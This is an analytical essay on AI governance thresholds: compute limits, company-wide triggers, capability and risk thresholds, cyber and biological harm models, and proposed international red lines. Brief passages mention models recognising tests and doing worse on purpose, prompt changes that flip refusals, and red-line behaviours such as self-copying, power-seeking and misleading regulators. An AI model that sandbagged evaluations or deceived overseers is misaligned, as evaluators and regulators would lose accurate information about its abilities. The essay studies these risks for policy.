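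Later stages of training are harder to account for in a compute threshold. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to improve its reasoning. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised against counting the compute used in such stages, because it was usually about 1 percent of the amount used in pretraining and developers repeated the stages often. But they also cited estimates that these stages could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in pretraining compute would. A model pretrained with 10^24 operations could then perform like one pretrained with more than 10^25.

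That advice is now out of date. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. California and the EU were right to include later training in their compute counts, even if it is hard to measure.

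Neither counts inference compute, the operations a model performs when people use it. A model that works on a problem for longer, or tries it many times, can solve harder problems without further training. A model with 400 billion parameters uses 8 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens while working on a problem. Working on 12.5 million such problems would take 10^25 operations, none of which counts towards the threshold. Ansari found that the EU Act, the revoked American order and the emerging British rules did not address inference, and considers training thresholds necessary but insufficient.

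The effect of inference is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that progress sped up on most of its measures at about the time developers increased both. Progress did not speed up on a test that allowed a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Leaving inference out of a threshold is less serious for models already over it, since their developers have to evaluate them anyway and can allow plenty of inference in the tests. The main concern is a model below the threshold that becomes dangerous when someone uses a lot of compute to run it.

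### A quantity whose strength changes

The hazard of an AI model is what it can do, whereas compute describes how it was trained. A model trained with 10^26 operations on useless data might not be able to do anything of interest. Compute is therefore not a hazard in the way that benzene's carcinogenicity is, because benzene can cause leukaemia wherever it is.

Training compute is more like the chlorine in a tank. An inspector can measure either amount, and more of either usually means more danger, though neither measures how safely the owner behaves. But a tonne of chlorine is as toxic now as it was ten years ago, while the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year. If chlorine became three times as toxic every year, a 10-tonne threshold would, after two years, exempt tanks as dangerous as 89 tonnes had been at the start. A company can also drain a tank, but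 a trained model keeps its abilities, and anyone with the file can copy it without using any training compute.

One remedy is to adjust the count for efficiency, much as the Seveso directive sets lower thresholds for more toxic substances. Heim and Koessler call the adjusted figure effective compute. If methods had become nine times more efficient since a reference year, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations would have an effective compute of 1.8 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. They consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. Regulators would need to know a company's secret methods, and the right multiplier may differ between writing code and designing proteins.

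### Deciding which models to catch

Erben and colleagues recommend using the EU threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, instead of tracking a fixed level of capability. They would count all computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters of the finished model, with specific exclusions. A company would notify the Commission when it commits resources to pretraining, and regulators would review the threshold regularly. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, and that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

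Their target fits the wording of the AI Act, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, and it keeps the number of files manageable. But it has a serious weakness as a way of preventing catastrophes, because a model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen can still do so after 20 better models have appeared. A threshold that rises with the frontier would exempt that model from scrutiny just as more people became able to build one like it.

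There may still be good reasons to raise a threshold. Heim and Koessler mention that models of a certain size may prove fairly harmless, and that society may learn to defend itself. Lowering the threshold would also extend the rules to developers with far smaller budgets. If training efficiency triples each year, the $14 million capability would cost about $1.6 million after two years, even if chip prices stayed the same.

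Legislators could use two thresholds, as the Seveso directive does. One would rise as frontier models used more compute and would determine which developers had to do expensive evaluations, while the other would fall as training became more efficient and would determine which had to submit a short notification. The Commission would then at least know who could build a model that matched earlier frontier models.

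### Limits that stop training

Some people want to prohibit training above a compute threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, called in 2023 for a limit on the compute anyone may use for training, to be lowered as methods improve. A draft treaty that his institute published in 2025 would ban training above 10^24 operations, a limit that Llama 3.1 exceeded by a factor of 38.

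The argument for a cap is that checking a model at release may be too late, because a company can use it internally, or thieves can steal it, before any regulator has seen it. Developers also can't predict what capabilities more compute will bring. Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's loss data that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Rival governments could verify a cap more easily than each other's safety tests, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity in one place.

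Unlike a gate, a compute cap blocks every model above the threshold, including harmless ones, so the medicines and other benefits of those models would be lost. A developer can't rebut the cap by showing that a larger model is safe, because the evidence would have to come from a model that the cap forbids. These losses are easier to defend if the worst case is extinction and the pause gives researchers time to learn something.

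Drift, the fall in the compute needed for a given capability as efficiency improves, is harder to deal with. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year for ten years, a capability that once took 10^25 operations would take 1.7 × 10^20, which a single A100 could perform in less than a week. Efficiency may never improve that much, and a cap would slow the research that drives it. But if the cap had to fall every year, it would cover ever smaller machines, and governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary businesses and universities. A compute cap is therefore best suited to gaining a few years.

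OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing limits on pretraining loss instead of compute. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each developer could commit not to cross a given loss until it had reached a milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models. The limit would then include a condition for lifting it, which a compute cap alone lacks. Loss also reflects training efficiency, which is why a METR employee, speaking personally, called it "directionally much better than just compute."

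But loss also fails to capture gains from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A loss limit set just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed every advance in reasoning during that period. Loss is also difficult to compare between companies because it depends on how each one divides text into tokens and what data it uses.

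Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve, and he thinks a full system would have to make up for several such drawbacks. Lorica summarises two of Anthropic's worries about a loss limit. Developers would use reinforcement learning more heavily, despite its own safety problems, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. A compute cap would also create both incentives.

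### Thresholds for companies

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that laws should cover companies instead of models. The trigger could be annual spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion. Much of the danger depends on how a company behaves as a whole, including how well it guards its models and what it does with them before release. A company-wide trigger also avoids arguments over whether an updated model counts as new and whose compute counts when one model is distilled from another. Spending includes the cost of reinforcement learning and experiments, so changes in developers' methods should affect a spending trigger less than a compute threshold.

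Revenue is a worse test than spending. An earlier federal draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, according to FPF. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the federal bills, pointed out that a lab with rich investors and nothing to sell could train frontier models without having any duties under the bill. The July version of the FRONTIER Act closed that gap by applying its basic duties from the day a developer reached the compute threshold and letting its fuller duties depend on development spending. For the top tier, which covered roughly five companies, the financial thresholds rose to $5 billion and $10 billion.

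California's combination of compute and revenue gives these results:

| Developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | Yes | Yes | Full |
| Well-funded lab with nothing to sell | Yes | No | Lighter |
| Large retailer with small models | No | Yes | None |
| Small lab with a very efficient model | No | No | None |

Applying the full duties only to developers that meet both conditions spares companies that could not afford to comply, but it also exempts a rich lab that does not meet both from publishing a safety framework. A spending test would cover that lab, but it might also cover a large company whose AI only recommends films, unless the law were also limited to developers of powerful models.

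Small labs that train models efficiently fall outside every version of the compute threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. The model was trained with less compute than the EU threshold, yet it performed about as well as some of the best American models of the time. The Commission could designate such a model under the AI Act, but it would have to find out what the model can do.

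## Capability triggers and risk estimates in AI rules

A capability trigger makes a rule apply once tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, or once its developer expects the model to have it. The leading AI companies based their safety policies on such triggers, which they call capability thresholds. Some researchers also want risk thresholds, which limit the probability or expected amount of harm.

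### How a capability trigger works

A company first names an ability that could lead to very serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then tests new models for that ability with exam questions, simulated tasks, and trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. If a model shows the ability, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or better protection against theft of the model.

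The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a threshold for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to produce and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model's cyber capability is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a threshold for models that help with cyberattacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) set the three companies' wording side by side in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and found it hard to compare.

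The consequences of reaching a capability trigger also differ. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability, which could create entirely new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development. Anthropic's triggers originally worked as conditional bans. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to take alone.

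### Hazard or risk

The Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds are hazard triggers, because applying them requires assessing what a model can do but not estimating how many terrorists or criminals would try to use it. They are still hazard triggers even if the companies chose the abilities, such as those related to weapons, because of the harm they expected. EU legislators also had expected harm in mind when they listed carcinogens, and the resulting bans are still hazard rules because they apply without an estimate of each product's risk.

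Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, by contrast, is risk-based as written because it is based on expected harm. That harm depends on the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage they do. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold.

The hazard triggers also depend partly on context, which chemical lists do not. Benzene causes leukaemia regardless of what other products are available, but whether a model "significantly helps" someone depends on the help they could get elsewhere. If a search engine gave equally good instructions, the same model would provide less extra help.

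Companies have often had to apply these triggers without a clear test result. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower biological threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that it was. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. In each case the company acted because it could not exclude the capability, so the trigger works as a presumption, like the default containment level for gene-drive laboratories in Germany. But a German laboratory has to persuade a state authority that the presumption is wrong in its case, while an AI company decides that for itself.

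### Three kinds of threshold

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. They argued that capabilities are a better guide to danger and should be the main trigger for safeguards. They considered risk the ideal basis for decisions, because it is what regulators ultimately care about, but found estimates of it too unreliable to use that way.

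They saw several advantages in stating an acceptable level of risk. Companies can use the same unit for different dangers, so that they do not spend heavily on a small one and neglect a large one. A company that sets the level before it sees the results can't decide afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable. A limit on risk also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

The main obstacle was estimating the risk. There were few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge was split between companies, which understood their models, and governments, which had intelligence about attackers. Companies would also have a reason to estimate low. For example, if releasing a model adds a 0.01 percent chance that someone acquires a biological weapon, the expected toll is 100 deaths for a weapon that would kill a million people, but one death for a weapon that would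 kill 10,000. A company could therefore lower its estimate a hundredfold by assuming a less deadly weapon, and outsiders couldn't show that the assumption was false.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using risk thresholds mostly indirectly. A company would decide how much risk was acceptable, model how particular abilities could lead to harm, and set its capability thresholds where the estimated risk became too high. It would then base its decisions mainly on tests for those abilities. The risk estimates should be only one input to the capability thresholds, alongside expert judgement and ordinary engineering principles such as having more than one safeguard. If the estimates improved, they could be given more weight.

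They also complained that companies focused on whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid too little attention to how likely that harm was, which could make thresholds too strict. This is the usual objection to hazard rules, and it is fair where the likelihood is roughly known but much weaker where the only figure is a guess.

Deciding how much risk to accept is difficult even with good estimates. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable annual probability ranges from one in a million under a British rule for transporting dangerous substances to one in 100 billion under a Swiss rule for fixed installations and tunnels. AI regulators who copied a rule from another industry could therefore choose limits that differ by a factor of 100,000. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) found no major AI framework that states acceptable risk in numbers, whereas aviation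 standards allow critical systems such as flight controls at most one failure in a billion hours. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but does not specify an acceptable probability.

### Pricing an AI-assisted cyberattack

Anterola and colleagues tried to fill in the missing numbers. For each kind of cyberattack, they multiply three quantities:

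expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

One analysis starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this among ten kinds of attack, from stolen passwords to the compromise of a whole country's systems, and then estimates what a capable AI model would add.

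For example, they assume that criminals make 50,000 attempts a year to take over a large company's network and demand a ransom. Half succeed, at $4 million each, which comes to $100 billion. A model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add 5,000 attempts with a 60 percent success rate:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The total for all ten kinds depends on who can use the model:

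| Access | Extra expected harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Only vetted customers can use it | $0.32 billion |
| Only the developer's staff can use it | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with a benchmark of $1 billion a year, taken from SB 53. Getting below it would require safeguards that cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under open online access. The finding that open access exceeds the benchmark is fairly robust within the model, since it holds even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. The result for vetted customers is much less robust, because it depends on guesses about how well vetting keeps criminals out.

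The model leaves out the help that AI gives to defenders. If that help cancelled out all the extra low-skill crime, such as phishing, about $18 billion of the extra harm would remain. The model's estimates of attack success also conflict. The 60 percent success rate comes from tests on a simulated network, but multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack gives 8.4 percent. With the lower figure, the extra harm from the two kinds of attack that use this rate falls from $18 billion to $2.5 billion.

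### A threshold without the dollars

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold for cyber capability on a simulated attack, not on any of these sums. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. A model crosses the threshold if it completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts fixed in advance. No model did this before 2026. In ten attempts each, Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded, GPT-5.5 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview succeeded six times.

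These results are a good reason for a common threshold. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview triggered nothing under it, despite doing better on the test. Under the proposal, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

Anterola and colleagues start by basing thresholds on expected harm but end up with a hazard trigger. They acknowledge that their threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed, yet those figures support a different threshold. According to their model, an AI that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it, mostly through fraud and other low-skill crime. That is nearly three quarters of the total for Mythos Preview and about 50 times the benchmark. The trigger therefore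 comes much too late if the estimate is right, and if it is wrong, the estimate gives little support to any threshold.

The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky run. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval it uses, a single success always meets that condition. This is acceptable for a hazard trigger, since one completed attack shows that the model is capable of it. False negatives are the bigger danger, because a model that succeeded 5 percent of the time would have a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts. Testers would need 59 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

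### What happens if the losses have a fat tail

The model assigns a fixed loss to each kind of attack, regardless of severity: $3 billion for a successful attack on critical infrastructure and $10 billion for the compromise of a whole country's systems. Weitzman's dismal theorem concerns expected values when the worst losses have no upper limit.

The two most destructive kinds of attack barely affect the published total. AI adds only about $10 million a year through them, because the model assumes that people drawn to such attacks by AI nearly always fail. If the published losses are instead treated as minimums, and larger losses follow the power law used earlier for accidents (with a = 0.8) but cannot exceed 10,000 times the minimum, the average loss rises about 28-fold. For a national compromise, that cap is $100 trillion, close to a year of world output.

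The table shows the effect of that change and of raising the success rate to 10 percent, the model's rate for existing attackers of this kind.

| Assumption about the two worst kinds of attack | Harm AI adds through them, open access | Total harm from all ten kinds, vetted customers |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $0.01 billion | $0.32 billion |
| Fat-tailed losses | $0.26 billion | $0.34 billion |
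| 10 percent success rate | $0.6 billion | $0.37 billion |
| Both | $16.5 billion | $1.8 billion |

Neither change alone affects the verdict on vetted access, but together they push vetted access over the $1 billion benchmark. The higher success rate is also more plausible for vetted access than for open access, because Anterola and colleagues expect vetting to stop amateurs but not government-backed attackers, who are more skilled and would pose as ordinary customers.

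The fat-tail objection does not change the finding about open access, because those totals are already far above the benchmark. It matters for the decision companies find difficult, which is whether they can safely offer a dangerous model to a limited group. Anterola and colleagues used single estimates throughout and left full probability distributions for later, which would help but would still require somebody to choose the cap.

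An annual average also combines frequent small crimes with rare catastrophes. A hundred thousand frauds of $10,000 each add as much to it as one $1 billion blackout. SB 53's figure refers to a single incident, whereas most of the $67.9 billion comes from small crimes that insurers and police deal with every day. Regulators who fear a catastrophe should look at the large losses separately.

### No attacks to count

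The same formula produces no number for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the annual number is effectively zero, nobody has observed the chance of success, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts on biological attacks also lack the yearly figures that let experts on cybercrime correct a bad estimate.

Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. AI has helped most with planning and information. If an attacker has only a 1 percent chance of completing a later stage that requires laboratory skill, perfect planning cannot raise the overall chance above 1 percent. This is reassuring as long as the later stages stay difficult. But attackers may have several ways to complete a stage, and two independent routes that each work 10 percent of the time give a 19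 percent chance that at least one works. Automated laboratories and design software could also make the practical stages easier.

The evidence so far is mixed. A 2024 RAND study found no significant difference between attack plans that people made with and without AI help. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 raised people's scores for written laboratory protocols 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just short of a twofold warning level. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so the differences between models could be noise.

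Setting the threshold still requires a test that covers the whole process, that other organisations have validated and that the best models have not already mastered. It also requires experts to estimate how much AI helps at each of the difficult practical stages. Once they have, Anterola and colleagues would set the threshold at a level such as a doubling of the chance of success. They would require that doubling at the 90th percentile of simulated outcomes, with the gain concentrated in the practical stages.

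However, a ratio is a poor measure of danger. If an attack would kill a million people, doubling a one-in-a-million chance of it adds one expected death, while doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance adds 10,000. Koessler and colleagues recommended measuring increases in absolute terms for this reason, noting that 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from sharks. But an absolute measure requires the baseline probability, and nobody has a reliable one for biological attacks.

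### When AI speeds up AI research

Automated AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, so it has no single route to harm whose risk a model could estimate. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their threshold for this domain on the speed of progress. A company crosses the threshold if its models improve at least five times faster than an earlier trend for at least three months. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

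The rule is meant to reconcile two company policies. OpenAI's threshold refers to progress at five times the 2024 speed for "several months", while Anthropic's refers to a doubling, which Anterola and colleagues take to mean twice the normal speed for one year. Three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months of progress, and a year at twice the normal speed produces 24. In both cases, that is 12 months more progress than the same period would normally produce.

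The rule was applied to Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's best model scored 145 in November 2025, and 134 days later Mythos Preview scored 161. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, so the company did not cross the threshold.

The equivalence does not hold for slower but longer accelerations. A company that kept improving at four times the trend would never cross the threshold, but after a year it would be three years ahead of the trend, three times the amount that both policies supposedly treat as the limit. A rule based on accumulated extra progress would avoid this problem.

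Anthropic's threshold can also be met before any acceleration is measured, because it applies if the company can "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

Acting on an expectation is sensible when waiting for proof could mean acting too late, and it imposes little burden when the measures it triggers are mild. The measures here include research into stronger security, detailed logs of AI development and published risk reports with outside review. If the policy required a pause, Anthropic would have a strong incentive to forecast slower progress. A regulator who wanted to attach heavier consequences to a forecast would need someone other than the company to make it. Under the fivefold rule, a doubling would not trigger anything, whether a company expected it or had already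 observed it.

### Problems with the risk models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, lists the field's unsolved problems. Most risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. If an attack has three steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, it succeeds 12.5 percent of the time when the steps are independent, but 50 percent of the time when the AI can do either all three or none. With ten inputs, modelers would have to estimate how 45 pairs are related, so adding detail to a model can make it less reliable.

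Most models also describe a single moment, although defenders fix weaknesses and attackers change their methods over time. No model covers every way things could go wrong, so the experts regarded many estimates as lower bounds. Lower bounds are useful for deciding which safeguard to add first, but a regulator who wants to know whether a system is safe enough needs an upper bound.

The hardest part of modelling these risks is checking the results. Researchers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes in these models have never happened. They can test whether a model's results stay stable when they vary its inputs, though a stable model may still be wrong. Some use AI models in place of scarce human experts, which raises the awkward possibility that AI systems will help estimate their own danger. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different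 assumptions and comparing them. If the models give different estimates of a risk but the same safeguard reduces it most in each, a company can still use that result.

These problems suggest that the 2024 advice still holds. That advice was close to what experts thought at the time. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, who answered in September and October 2024 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

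| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable methods makes risk thresholds hard to use | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
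| Crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as no release | 0.00 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

An average of exactly zero could mean that most respondents had no opinion or that they disagreed with one another. Respondents from companies were also less keen than others on telling an independent public body when a model crossed a capability threshold, averaging 0.50 against 1.33. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, so it may overstate support for them. It also predates the first AI to complete the simulated network attack.

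### What tests can miss

A capability trigger works only if the test finds the ability, and testers can miss it by giving the model too little time or money. On the simulated network, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt within the official limit might therefore succeed for an attacker who uses ten times as many tokens. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers (Anthropic 2026).

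Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial changes to a prompt made leading models switch between refusing and accepting harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, and may then do worse on purpose. The survey's experts were already worried about such limits on testing in 2024, giving an average rating of 1.21 to the statement that they make capability thresholds hard to set and apply.

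Good tests can also become useless as models improve. The best models now answer nearly all the older questions about planning a biological attack, so those questions no longer help identify which models are more worrying. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like".

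Companies can respond by applying safeguards whenever they cannot rule out an ability, as OpenAI did with Astra. This guards against false negatives and gives developers a reason to improve their tests. But if the tests can never rule out the ability in an advanced model, the trigger will apply to all advanced models and distinguish between them no better than a compute threshold would. That is tolerable when the trigger only requires better security. A ban would be very expensive, because companies would have to withhold every new model until someone invented a better test.

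### Nineteen days in the summer of 2026

Governments can also act without a published threshold. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6.

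The episode shows how quickly a government can stop the use of a model. EU regulators, by comparison, needed years to evaluate a restriction on PFAS. Speed is valuable if a model proves dangerous after release. A company also cannot avoid a threshold that nobody has announced.

But a company that does not know the threshold cannot test for it before release or collect evidence to dispute a finding that its model crossed it. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether officials acted on a dangerous ability, an estimate of risk or something else, and researchers can't check later whether the withdrawal was a false positive. An emergency power would work better alongside published capability triggers, with officials required to explain afterwards why the triggers had not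 been enough.

### Red lines

Some people want governments to agree to ban certain AI abilities or behaviour, whatever safeguards are in place. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit a danger instead of managing it.

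Western and Chinese scientists had drawn up a list in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions to increase its power unduly
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses
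- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about any of these things

In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts agreed that a company should pause development and deployment if a model crosses a red line (average score 1.27). They agreed much less strongly that it should pause development if a model crosses an ordinary capability threshold (0.50).

A red line based on an ability is a hazard trigger with a ban attached, so more depends on its wording than on a gate's. For example, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in six out of ten attempts. One reader could conclude that it had crossed the cyberattack red line, and another that a simulation proves nothing about real financial losses. Governments would need to agree on a test before they could enforce the rule, and they would face the same problems with budgets, sample sizes and models that recognise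 tests.

The lines would also impose different burdens. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to design a weapon of mass destruction, so society gives up little by forbidding AI to help, provided the ban doesn't also remove useful knowledge of biology. That line fits Gardiner's conditions for acting on the worst case well. The rule against self-improvement without human approval could be a light burden or an extremely heavy one, depending on what counts as approval. If one signature at the start of a project is enough, companies could work much as they do now. If a person has to approve each change, the rule would slow down research that AI increasingly does by itself, and governments would need a way to check that their rivals were slowing down too.
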